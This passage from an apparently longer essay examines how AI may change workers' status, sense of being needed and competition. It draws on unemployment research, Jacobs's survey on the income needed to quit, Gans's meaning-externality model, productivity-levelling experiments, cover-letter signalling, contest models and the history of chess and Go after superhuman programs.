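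Research on unemployment gives another reason to look at the local group. In studies the review describes, losing a job harmed people's well-being more when the people around them had jobs. If AI displaced most of a profession at once, each person might lose less standing among their neighbours than someone laid off alone does today, though they would all still lose their wages.

### Measuring it among the 40 engineers

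Before the AI system arrives, the director can privately ask each engineer whose judgment they respect and whose advice they seek. Because 39 colleagues answer about each engineer, the results depend less on self-image than self-ratings would. In the same survey, each engineer could rate their satisfaction with work and say how respected they feel and where they think they rank. Repeating the survey six months after the system arrives would show whether satisfaction changes with respect, with rank, or with neither.

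The agency could test whether its engineers would give up pay for a title by offering them a real choice between a 4 per cent raise and a 2 per cent raise with the title of principal engineer. Someone who takes the title may want standing or a better chance of a job elsewhere. Using the title only inside the agency would reduce the second motive. The director could also offer a say over repair priorities without a title, and see who prefers that.

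Several things could mislead the director. Pay is easy to look up but may not affect status. Anderson and his co-authors mention a university research group in which technical skill mattered most for status and income did not matter at all. Colleagues may also respect confidence rather than ability. And the engineers may be comparing themselves with old classmates at private firms rather than with each other. *Money and Success*, a survey study of siblings and birth order, finds that people care more about their position relative to friends than relative to parents or siblings.

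Forty people is also a small sample. If the true correlation between standing and satisfaction were 0.45, the survey could easily give anything from about 0.16 to 0.67, and it would almost certainly miss an effect as small as the one Boyce found by following people over time. Publishing the results would do more damage than a wrong estimate, because it would give the engineers a new official ranking to compete over and a reason to trade favourable ratings at the next survey.

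## Estimating what being needed is worth, and what a machine substitute does to it

A survey of pay and rank would miss what the cable expert loses when colleagues no longer need to ask. Being needed has no market price, so researchers have to estimate its value indirectly, from what happens to people who lose their work and from how much money people would accept to give it up.

### What work provides besides pay

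In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed, leaving about three quarters of families with nobody in work. Their book *Marienthal* (1933) describes people who had far more free time but did less with it. Clubs lost members, and loans from the workers' library fell by almost half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging for them. The researchers secretly timed people walking down the main street and found that the men walked more slowly than the women and stopped more often. Many women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had households to run, and the researchers considered them unpaid rather than unemployed.

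That contrast suggests that having people depend on one's work helps, even if the work is unpaid. But families in Marienthal were also living on very little relief money, so the study cannot separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income.

Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra separated the effect of work from the effect of pay in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), an experiment with 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh. They randomly gave some participants about two months of paid work collecting simple data, gave others the same weekly amount without any work, and compared both with a control group. The job raised an index of psychological well-being by about a fifth of a standard deviation relative to the control group, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. Cash alone had a much smaller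 effect. Of those with jobs, 66 per cent were willing to give up cash payments and keep working for a while without pay.

This is strong evidence that a job can be worth more than its wage, and it gives some support to proposals for guaranteed jobs. It is weaker evidence about the value of being needed, because the job also gave people a routine and a reason to leave their shelters, in a place where they had little else to do. Some may also have volunteered in the hope of more paid work later.

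Psychologists have studied being needed more directly as mattering, the sense of being significant to other people. Morris Rosenberg and Claire McCullough introduced the idea in *Mattering* (1981) and argued that other people's dependence on us ties us to society as much as our dependence on them does. In the surveys they analysed, adolescents who felt they mattered little to their parents tended to have lower self-esteem and more symptoms of depression. Gregory Elliott, Suzanne Kao and Ann-Marie Grant (2004) divided mattering into awareness (others notice me), importance (others care what happens to me) and reliance (others turn to me for help).

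An AI system mainly threatens reliance. Colleagues will still notice the cable expert in the corridor and ask after the expert's family, and a grandfather's grandchildren will presumably still love him after the school bus replaces his Tuesday school run. That should soften the loss, but it also means that a questionnaire that adds all three parts together could miss most of it.

### What it would take to make people quit

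In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) tried to put a price on the non-monetary value of work by surveying 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. The polling organisation More in Common ran the survey in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works in addition to holding a post at Oxford.

He starts from a formula for the smallest guaranteed income that would persuade a worker to quit:

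income needed = wage + (non-monetary value of working − non-monetary value of life outside the job) / α

Here α is how much the person values an extra unit of money, so dividing by it turns the other values into money. Suppose an engineer earning 50,000 a year gets purpose, company and standing worth 10,000 from the job, and could get 4,000 worth of the same things from volunteering. The engineer would need 56,000 a year to quit, while someone who works only for the pay would need 50,000.

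Jacobs asked workers how important various features of work were to them and sorted 6,224 of them into four profiles by the kind of feature they rated highest. He then offered them a guaranteed income in place of their job, starting at 60 per cent of their salary and rising in steps of 10 points to 120 per cent, and let them keep their benefits.

| Profile | What the worker values most | Share of workers | Median income needed to quit, as % of salary | Share who refused even 120% |
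|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning, contributing to society | 33% | 90% | 23% |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% |
| Community | Belonging and meeting people | 23% | 80% | 17% |
| Status-driven | Social status or recognition | 17% | 70% | 17% |

The profiles were spread evenly across income levels, and intrinsic workers were almost as common among craft workers as among managers. The profiles varied more between countries, with 38 per cent of workers in the United States being transactional, compared with 19 per cent in Denmark, which has a more generous welfare state.

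These shares depend partly on how Jacobs broke ties. About a third of the classified workers gave their highest score to two or three kinds of feature at once, and he put each of them in the profile where a score that high was rarest. Pay and benefits got the maximum score most often, so someone who rated pay and purpose as equally vital counted as intrinsic. Some workers in the other three profiles therefore rated pay as highly as the kind of feature that defines their profile.

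Overall, a slight majority of workers would quit for 80 per cent of their salary, and about three quarters would quit for 100 per cent. One fifth refused even 120 per cent. That share was between 16 and 18 per cent in the three Western countries and 29 per cent in India, where the online sample was mostly graduates.

So most people would accept less than their wage to stop working. They value free time and what they would do with it more than everything they would miss about the job. The formula can explain both this result and the refugees who offered to work for free, because the value of working depends on what life offers outside it. In a camp with almost nothing to do, a dull job may be the best thing available.

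Jacobs estimated what purpose adds by comparing intrinsic and transactional workers of similar income, age and occupation. Among those who accepted one of his offers, intrinsic workers wanted 1.85 percentage points more of their salary. That comparison leaves out the people who refused every offer, and intrinsic workers were the most likely to refuse. A model that treats the refusers as wanting some unknown amount above 120 per cent of their salary puts the difference at 5.77 points. On an American salary of $60,000, the two estimates come to $1,110 and $3,462 a year. Neither is the full value of purpose, since transactional workers may get some from their jobs too. Being needed can only be part of what intrinsic workers value, because the profile also includes learning and personal fulfilment.

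Status-driven workers asked for the least of all, though Jacobs had expected them to ask for more than transactional workers. He thinks many status-driven workers would use a guaranteed income to pursue a more prestigious career. When he asked what people would do if they lost their job and received a basic income, 55 per cent of status-driven workers said they would look for paid work or start a business, compared with 39 per cent of transactional workers. Some form of leisure was chosen by 79 per cent of transactional workers.

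This explanation is incomplete, because once Jacobs adjusted for age, income and other characteristics, intrinsic and community workers were nearly as likely as status-driven ones to want more paid work. He adds that status-driven workers seem less attached to their present jobs and are more confident of finding others. But 17 per cent of them refused every offer, a slightly higher share than among transactional workers, so a minority may already have the standing they want.

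If Jacobs is right, status-driven workers ask for little to quit because they expect to find status elsewhere. An engineer who wants a grander title, for example, may find one at a private firm. But if AI reduced the demand for engineers everywhere, fewer such jobs would exist, and the low price these workers put on quitting today would understate what they would lose.

### How an unused machine can make a job worth less

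Jacobs's respondents had to imagine leaving their jobs. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, asks whether automation can harm workers who stay.

In his economic model, workers value not only pay but also producing something useful and knowing that the output depends on their own contribution. A pump operator can be glad that the streets are dry and that they would flood without her. If a machine appears that could credibly run the pumps, the streets stay just as dry, but the operator no longer makes the same difference. As with the cable expert, this loss occurs even if nobody uses the machine.

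The job is now less attractive at the same wage. If workers can easily go elsewhere, the employer has to pay more to fill it. If wages adjust only partly, workers bear some of the loss.

The following numbers are invented to show how this can lead to automation. A worker earns 10. A machine that produces the same output would cost 12 to build and run, so the employer keeps the worker. The worker could earn 14 elsewhere but accepts 10 because making a difference is worth another 4 to them. Then a developer demonstrates the machine in public. The worker no longer feels that the output depends on them, and the employer has to offer 14 to fill the job. The employer now does better by using the machine, although it is no better or cheaper than before. This happens whenever the lost meaning is worth more than the gap between the machine's cost and the old wage, which is 2 in this example.

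Before the demonstration, the developer could not have sold the machine without a loss, because no employer would pay 12 to replace a worker who costs 10. Afterwards, the employer will pay up to 14. Suppose the developer charges 13.5. The table shows how each party's position changes from before the demonstration. It also shows what happens if the worker cannot easily leave and the wage rises only to 11.

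| After the demonstration | Employer | Worker | Developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage would have to rise to 14, so the employer buys the machine at 13.5 | −3.5 | 0 | +1.5 | −2 |
| Wage rises only to 11, so the worker stays | −1 | −3 | 0 | −4 |

In the first case the worker breaks even by moving to the other job, where a wage of 14 makes up for the lost meaning. The employer pays 3.5 more for the same output, and the developer keeps only 1.5 of that. The rest goes on the machine, which costs more than the worker's time did. Developing the machine is therefore profitable but leaves people worse off in total. If no equally good job exists, the worker loses as well.

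In the second case nobody automates anything. Official statistics would record a small pay rise, although the worker is worse off by 3.

Gans calls the effect a "meaning externality". An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The demonstration affects every worker who does the same task, including those whose employers never buy the machine, and the developer has no reason to take their losses into account.

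He also distinguishes a machine's quality from its salience, or how much the public notices it. Suppose the developer improves the machine so that its output is worth 3 more than the worker's. It still costs 12, so its net cost is 9, and replacing the worker raises the total by 1 even after counting the lost meaning. Publicity weakens human work without adding to output. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an employer has to hear about a better machine before buying it.

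### Evidence for and against the model

Philosophers disagree about whether meaning requires making a difference, but Gans's model assumes only that workers care about making a difference and that a machine can take that away. Several studies come close to testing these assumptions.

In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019), Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni compared how people react to losing work to a robot and to another person. When people thought about other workers losing their jobs, 62 per cent preferred a human replacement to a robot. When they imagined losing their own job, only 37 per cent did. People felt that losing their job to a robot threatened their self-worth less than losing it to another person, but they worried more about their economic future.

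This is probably because people compare themselves with other people more than with machines. An engineer evidently sees a colleague who takes over their bridges as a rival, but doesn't see an AI system that way. Being replaced by a machine may therefore hurt a worker's pride less than being replaced by a person. However, everyone in these scenarios loses the job, so the study cannot show how people feel when they keep a job that a machine could do.

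In a more recent experiment, people did a task themselves. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to judge three slogans for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but some participants, chosen at random, were told that a human professional had written them and the others that an AI system had. Those told it was AI found the task slightly less meaningful, by about 0.07 standard deviations. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to suggest a slogan of their own at the end, a drop of 13 per cent, though most of the drop was among the Dutch participants.

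The lower effort fits Gans's model, since someone who thinks a machine can produce endless slogans has less reason to add one. But participants also thought the slogans were worse when they believed AI had written them. If they cared mainly about making a difference, poor machine slogans should have encouraged them to offer a better one. They may have found the task less engaging. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a substitute appears where there was none, because it compares a machine author with a human author, and a professional copywriter makes an amateur's slogan unnecessary too.

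Nikolova and colleagues also review research on AI and job quality. In one experiment with imagined jobs, people thought work would be less meaningful if AI did the creative part, mostly because they would have less freedom and fewer chances to use their skills. That loss comes from using the machine rather than from its existence. Surveys of whole working populations find hardly any link between AI and job satisfaction so far. One explanation is that US workers still used generative AI for only about 5 per cent of their working hours in early 2026. But low use does not explain the absence of Gans's effect, which doesn't require anybody to use the machine. Either most workers did not yet believe that AI could do their jobs, or the effect is small.

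One of Jacobs's findings looks more favourable to the model. Workers who thought AI was likely to take their job would accept a lower income to quit, and the drop was steeper among intrinsic workers than among transactional ones. At one standard deviation below the average level of perceived threat, intrinsic workers wanted 3.2 points more of their salary to quit than transactional workers did. The difference was 1.85 points at the average level, and the same trend implies about 0.5 points at one standard deviation above it. This is what one would expect if a machine substitute took away the extra value that intrinsic workers get from their jobs. But pessimistic people may both fear AI and settle for less, or people may accept a guaranteed income more readily when they expect to lose their wages. Jacobs says his data cannot show the direction of causation.

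SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) reports a survey of technology employees in which fear of displacement by AI was associated with compulsive overwork and burnout, most strongly among those who found their work most meaningful. Fear of losing a job is different from feeling unnecessary in it, though an employee could easily feel both.

The loss also depends on which tasks the machine can do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies found lower job satisfaction in jobs that were easier to automate, partly because those jobs were more repetitive. Those studies used data from 2013, before generative AI, so the pattern may no longer hold. If it does, AI would mostly take over work that few people would miss.

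For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer-based tasks they knew well, and compared the ratings with a patent-based index of AI exposure. Workers associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with emotional awareness, meeting in person and building relationships. The researchers then used language models to imitate the workers' ratings for about 10,000 further tasks, which covers more tasks but adds no new human opinions. Patents are also an imperfect guide to what AI can do, and nobody in the study had lost a task.

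At the agency, this would mean the system takes over much of the enjoyable design work and leaves the engineers to calm an angry mayor or train a nervous junior. They may well be needed for those things, but whether they enjoy being needed in that way depends on the engineer. Some probably chose engineering to avoid dealing with angry people.

Several of Gans's assumptions remain untested. Nobody has measured the monetary value of the feeling of making a difference (the 4 in the illustration) separately from useful output. It is also unclear whether a demonstration alone would reduce that feeling, how long the reduction would last, and whether employers would have to raise wages because of it. Feelings about AI can fade quickly. In one experiment that Nikolova and her co-authors review, access to ChatGPT made people more satisfied with their jobs, but the effect was gone after two weeks.

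A further difficulty is that most workers know their employer could hire somebody else, yet many still find their work meaningful. They may take pride in being the person who happens to do the job, and if so, they might keep that pride when a machine could do it too. But a machine may be different, because hiring a human replacement takes that person away from other useful work, whereas a software system can take on one more task without leaving another undone.

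The director could test the demonstration effect by showing the system to 20 engineers three months before the other 20, without letting anyone use it, and comparing how needed the two groups feel. But with only 20 people in each group, the test would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.07 standard deviations would take about 3,200 people in each group, so only a very large employer or a government could run that test.

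### Being needed and being respected

People value being needed for the purpose it gives them, but losing it can also lower their status. Enke (2026), in *Market Prices as a Moral Currency*, asked one group of people how much respect workers in 259 occupations deserve for their work, and asked another how much each occupation contributes to society. The average ratings for each occupation correlated at 0.81, so perceived contribution accounts for about two thirds of the differences in respect, while income alone accounts for about 9 per cent. An occupation rated 10 points higher for contribution on a 100-point scale was typically rated about 6 points higher for respect.

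The survey concerned respect for what people do, not the equal respect owed to everyone. If people came to think that engineers contribute less because a system could do their work, they would probably respect engineers less. But the correlation compares occupations at one time, so it does not show what happens when one of them becomes easier to replace. Respondents judged how much the work contributes, not how much society would lose if humans stopped doing it. They might keep crediting engineers for safe bridges as long as engineers sign the inspection reports.

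People also judge contribution partly by pay. In another survey, Enke showed 1,258 respondents an example wage for an occupation, drawn at random from the bottom, middle or top of its pay range. Those who saw a higher wage thought the occupation contributed more. The effect was about 90 per cent larger for occupations whose contribution people found harder to judge, often those furthest from the final consumer. A profession whose wages fall because of AI could therefore lose respect even if its work is as useful as ever, and this risk is probably greater for a specialist in cable corrosion than for a bus driver. In Gans's model, by contrast, an employer may have to raise wages to make up for lost meaning, which would lead outsiders to think more highly of a job while the person doing it felt less needed.

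Pay should matter less to these judgments inside the agency, because colleagues can see directly who worked out why the pumping station floods. They will also be the first to notice when the system does this work instead.

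## Judging what happens when AI lifts everyone's performance

Once all 40 engineers use the system, the agency's work should improve, but this can affect their standing in different ways. The gap between the best and weakest engineers may narrow. Everyone's reports may look good, so that a good report no longer shows who the good engineers are. Or everyone may produce more, with the same chance as before of winning the same prize. These effects can all happen at once, but each needs its own evidence.

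### Who gains most from the help

Levelling is the narrowing of performance gaps when AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes early experiments that found a lot of it. In Noy and Zhang's (2023) experiment with 444 college-educated professionals, access to ChatGPT raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations and made them faster. Those who had done worse without it gained more. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as they began to use an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average, but novices and less skilled agents gained 30 to 34 per cent and the most experienced gained little. For example, a novice who resolved two issues an hour would now resolve about 2.6, while a veteran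 who resolved three would still resolve about three.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, interprets that result as a sign that the assistant spread the methods of the more capable agents. If so, the best agents lose some of the novices' deference as well as their lead, because novices can get the same methods from the assistant. At Alibaba, the AI shortened chats and raised customer ratings, but there were signs that it disrupted top performers' work.

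Cruces and his co-authors tested whether levelling also works between people with different levels of education. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Among those without the assistant, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less. The gap was 0.139 among those who had it, about a quarter as large.

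If each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, a random person from the better-educated group would beat a random person from the other group about 65 per cent of the time without AI and 54 per cent of the time with it. Education still helps with AI, but the result of a single comparison is close to chance.

Right afterwards, everyone answered questions about the business problem without the assistant. Among those who had used it, the better educated were now 0.200 standard deviations ahead of the less educated. The less educated still did better than similar people who had never had the assistant, so they had learned something. But Cruces and colleagues found that people did much better in this part only if they had used the assistant heavily and worked hard on the task themselves.

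Other studies found that AI widened gaps in performance. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) tracked the spread of AI among 160,097 software developers and found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones. An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs made no clear difference on average, because those who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Unlike a support agent, who gets a suggested answer to the customer's question, an entrepreneur has to decide which advice to follow, which probably takes judgment that weaker entrepreneurs lack.

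Whether AI narrows or widens the gap between workers can also depend on how one measures it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Less active developers gained more from AI, but a larger percentage gain can still leave a wider gap in absolute terms. Suppose a less active developer goes from 10 contributions a month to 30, and a busier one goes from 100 to 220. The first has tripled their output and the second has little more than doubled it, but the gap between them has grown from 90 contributions to 190.

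Demirer's data run from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that finish whole tasks. People still have to review what the agents produce, so their work shifts from writing to checking. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, a theoretical paper from 2026, shows how this could widen gaps in skill. Suppose the system is wrong one time in ten, and reworking an answer is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is at least three in ten. A weak worker who can't tell good answers from bad ones sees a one-in-ten risk every time and never reworks anything. A strong worker recognises the bad answers and reworks only those. Only the strong worker keeps practising, so over time people end up either highly skilled or hardly skilled at all.

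This is a model, and the evidence on agents is still thin, but it describes a real danger for an agency that looks after bridges. With the system's help, its weakest engineers could write reports nearly as good as anyone's and still be the least likely to notice when a report is wrong.

### Which part of the job the system takes

AI can also change the standing of a whole occupation. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two American clerical jobs that, 40 years ago, seemed equally sure to be lost to computers. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen 39 per cent while their numbers have fallen 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages have fallen 13 per cent, but their numbers have risen 175 per cent.

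They argue that the difference lies in which tasks computers took over. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the tracking and pricing that had required training, leaving mainly counting and stocking. More people could do the job, so it paid less.

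Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 per cent. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary in job descriptions was, so they may sometimes have counted jargon as skill. Their data also end before generative AI.

They measured pay and employment, not respect. But Enke found that people judge an occupation's contribution partly by its pay, so its standing probably rises and falls with pay. Automating the inexpert part of a job should then raise the occupation's standing, and automating the expert part should lower it. But a change in an occupation's standing doesn't show who is better off. Nearly a third of the accounting clerks' jobs have gone, and the people who would have held them don't benefit from the occupation's higher standing. Someone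 who could not have qualified as an inventory clerk in 1980 may be glad of the job now, even if it earns less respect than it did.

The same tool can do both within one profession. Autor and Thompson write that AI takes over routine code for senior software engineers and leaves them the design of the system, but for juniors, writing code that works was the expert part of the job. They expect something similar in medicine, where doctors' pay may fall as AI learns to diagnose, while nurse practitioners gain if the rules let them take on more.

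This helps explain why the experiments on levelling had different results. In customer support, the assistant supplied the expert part, which was knowing the answer. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, describes a sales experiment in which a chatbot did the routine part for 40 human agents by filtering out uninterested customers. This left the agents with the harder conversations. Skilled agents worked as fast as before or faster, and less skilled ones slowed down.

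At the agency, a system that formats reports and looks up load tables would leave the engineers with the harder judgments, and those who make them well would probably be more admired. A system that diagnoses corrosion from photographs might let a technician do the cable expert's inspections. The region could then afford more inspections, but knowing about cables would no longer set anyone apart.

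### When everyone's letter is good

A signal is something observable, such as a cover letter or a degree, that others use to judge ability. AI can make a signal useless even if nobody's ability changes.

In the economist Michael Spence's account, a signal works because it takes strong candidates less effort to produce than weak ones. Suppose an employer would pay 100 for a strong worker and 60 for a weak one but can't tell them apart. Writing a letter that deals with the details of the job takes a strong candidate time and trouble worth 10, and a weak one time and trouble worth 50. If the letter raises pay by 40, only strong candidates gain by writing it. The employer can therefore trust it as a sign of ability, even though the letter itself is of no use.

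If AI cuts the cost of the letter to 1 for everyone, weak candidates write it too and the employer can't tell them from strong ones, which economists call pooling. If half the candidates are strong, the employer offers everyone the average, 80. Strong candidates now have 79 left after the cost of the letter, down from 90, while weak ones go from 60 to 79. Strong candidates can't do better by leaving the letter out, because the employer would take that as a sign of weakness. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), a model of the market for academic research assistants, links pooling to levelling, because the more AI lowers the cost of effort for weaker candidates, the more easily they can imitate strong ones.

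Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored the letters on nine points, giving double weight to whether they were tailored to the job, for example by showing an understanding of the task. A letter copied almost word for word from an earlier one got no credit for tailoring. The researchers could also see how long applicants took to apply after opening a job post. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half.

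In that period, applicants who spent longer on their letters wrote better ones and were more likely to complete the job well if hired. Employers evidently knew this, because a letter one standard deviation better improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for about $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By 2024 the same improvement was worth only about $15. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, the better ones had taken less time, and the quality of a letter no longer predicted how well the applicant would do the job.

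Galdin and Silbert estimated each applicant's ability and simulated how the market before ChatGPT would have worked if cover letters had carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Ratings, work histories and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability, so employers had to choose largely on price, and abler freelancers tend to charge more. Average wages fell by 5 per cent. Employers gained slightly, because lower prices more than made up for weaker workers, and the total value of the market fell by only about 1 per cent.

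So the best workers lost a good deal, though the market as a whole lost little. The simulation probably exaggerates the shift so far, because real employers in 2024 still gave some weight to a good letter. They can also use AI to screen applicants, or ask for trial tasks and further qualifications, which lengthen the obstacle course Hirsch described.

### Twice the output for the same prize

Applications on Freelancer.com got better after ChatGPT's release, and the average number per job rose from 29 to 63. Employers filled nearly the same share of jobs as before, so each application's chance of success fell by more than half.

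Economists have a standard model of such contests. Ten equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning is their share of everyone's total effort. A unit of effort costs *c*. A rival who puts in *x* units, while the other nine put in *Y* units between them, can expect to gain

100 × *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *c* × *x*.

Extra effort raises the chance of winning, but by less and less. It stops being worthwhile when the expected gain from a little more effort equals its cost:

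100 × *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)² = *c*.

Since the rivals are equal, they all choose the same *x*, and *Y* is 9*x*. The left side becomes 900*x* / 100*x*², or 9/*x*, so *x* = 9/*c*. Each rival therefore spends *c* × *x* = 9, whatever each unit of effort costs. Together they spend 90 to win a prize worth 100. Each has a 10 per cent chance of winning, so each ends up 1 ahead on average.

With *c* at 1, everyone puts in 9 units. If AI halves the cost, everyone puts in 18, so output doubles. None of the rivals is better off, because each still spends 9 and has a 10 per cent chance of winning.

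But nobody can safely ignore the new tool. If a rival stayed at 9 units while the others went up to 18, their chance of winning would fall to about 5 per cent. Adopting AI early brings a large gain, which lasts until the others have it too. If only one of the ten has AI and the others still put in 9 units each, that person does best by putting in about 46. This costs 23 and gives a 36 per cent chance of winning, for an expected gain of 13 instead of 1.

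Real rivals are seldom equal, and making them equal can make the contest more wasteful. If effort costs one rival three times as much as the other, then by the same method each spends 18.75, and the stronger wins 75 per cent of the time. Once AI makes their costs equal, each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning. The weaker rival now has more reason to try, so the stronger one has to try harder too.

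The model leaves out effects on anyone but the rivals. Doubling output that is useful to other people is a gain, but doubling the number of application letters mostly gives the employer more to read.

### Code and songs

Software development fits the model only in part, because rivalry doesn't explain why the gains shrink between writing code and releasing it. Demirer and his co-authors estimate that developers who adopted all the generations of AI tools made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes to a program), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and put out only 30 per cent more releases. The researchers attribute this drop to human bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code and get it ready to release. In their estimates, AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, so extra code achieves little unless people also spend more time reviewing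 and releasing it.

After release, the outcome looks more like a contest, because new apps compete for users' limited leisure time. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet new apps collected about the same total number of ratings in their first three months in 2025 as in 2024, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent. However, the extra apps may be bad, or users may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

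Extra output is sometimes useful. Demirer's paper cites research finding that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but many of the new titles found small audiences, and together they gave readers a real benefit.

The music figures look even more lopsided. The streaming service Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). But these tracks made up only 1 to 3 per cent of listening, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of their streams were fraudulent.

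In the contest model, half the effort would win half the prize. AI tracks do much worse than that on Deezer, partly because the company leaves them out of its recommendations, as its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) explains. They also compete with decades of older music as well as other new uploads. So the figures don't show that listeners reject AI music. In a blind test with two AI songs and one real one, 97 per cent of people couldn't tell the difference. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) adds that of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, 57 per cent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists.

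For musicians, Deezer's policy works like a rule that limits who may enter the contest. Without it, human musicians would presumably share listeners' time with many more rivals. If the number of equal rivals in the model doubles to 20, each spends 4.75 for a 5 per cent chance of winning, and the average gain falls from 1 to 0.25.

### The yearly prize and the head posts

The yearly prize is the purest contest at the agency. If each engineer used to enter one report and now enters three, the judges have to read 120 reports instead of 40, and they still have only one prize to give. Open-source software projects already face this problem. Scientific American mentions low-quality AI-driven submissions that use up their core developers' time.

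Levelling would also bring the best reports closer together in quality, so the result would depend more on luck and the judges' taste. That might be partly good, because if the usual winner wrote beautifully about ordinary engineering, a better engineer who writes badly now has a chance. But when colleagues can't tell how much of a report is the winner's own work, they have less reason to admire the winner, so the prize gives less status even though there is still only one.

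The head posts are better protected, because the agency has known most of the candidates for years. Colleagues remember who worked out why the pumping station floods, whatever is in the cover letters. Pooling will hurt outside applicants and recent recruits most, since they will have done nearly all the work they can show with the system. Competing for the posts won't take less time either. If twelve engineers each spend 50 hours on their applications today, the model predicts that they will still spend 50 hours and hand in twice as much.

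The director would probably notice the extra output first, because reports would arrive sooner and get longer within weeks, and length is easy to measure. It would take longer to see whether more bridges get repaired, just as the effect of AI on software releases built up gradually in Demirer's data. The next round of assessments would show smaller gaps between engineers, and the director might easily conclude that the weaker ones had become good engineers.

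The failure of signals would show last, because the agency may take a year to discover that it chose the wrong head. The director can check for it earlier by asking a few engineers to explain their latest reports without using the system. If the reports are equally good but the explanations vary in quality, the agency can no longer judge its engineers by their reports.

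## Judging what happens when AI is better than every human

One of the agency's 40 engineers is still the best, however much an AI system improves everyone's work. But if the system becomes better than all of them, that engineer is only the best human. Chess players have been in this position since the late 1990s and Go players since 2016, and mathematicians began to face it in 2026. Chess has thrived, while many young mathematicians say they are now less likely to stay in their field. The main difference seems to be what other people wanted from the players and the mathematicians.

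### Chess and Go after the machines won

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. The gap has since become enormous. The best humans have ratings of about 2,850, and computer rating lists put the best programs at about 3,600. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but under the usual formula a gap of 750 points gives the human an expected score of

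1 / (1 + 10^(750/400)) ≈ 0.013 points a game.

That is roughly one win, or two or three draws, in a hundred games.

Human chess still grew. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, though many had presumably stopped playing. Between March and August 2020, people watched about 41 million hours of chess on the streaming site Twitch, four times as many as in the previous six months. Strong machines evidently didn't prevent that boom, but lockdowns and popular streamers explain much of it, so it doesn't show that the machines are good for chess. Programs also play tournaments against each other at a far higher level than any human event, but only a small audience of enthusiasts watches.

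Pay at the very top has done less well. The prize fund for the world chess title match was $1.5 million in 1995 and $2.5 million in 2024, a drop of about a fifth after inflation. Two matches can't show that machines caused the drop, since sponsors and chess politics also affect prize funds.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind said more than 200 million people watched. Go had no later boom like the one in chess, but the number of players in Japan had been falling for decades before AlphaGo, so it is hard to say what effect the program had.

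AI's effect on the quality of play is clearer. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and these moves were more often good. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to break with traditional strategy.

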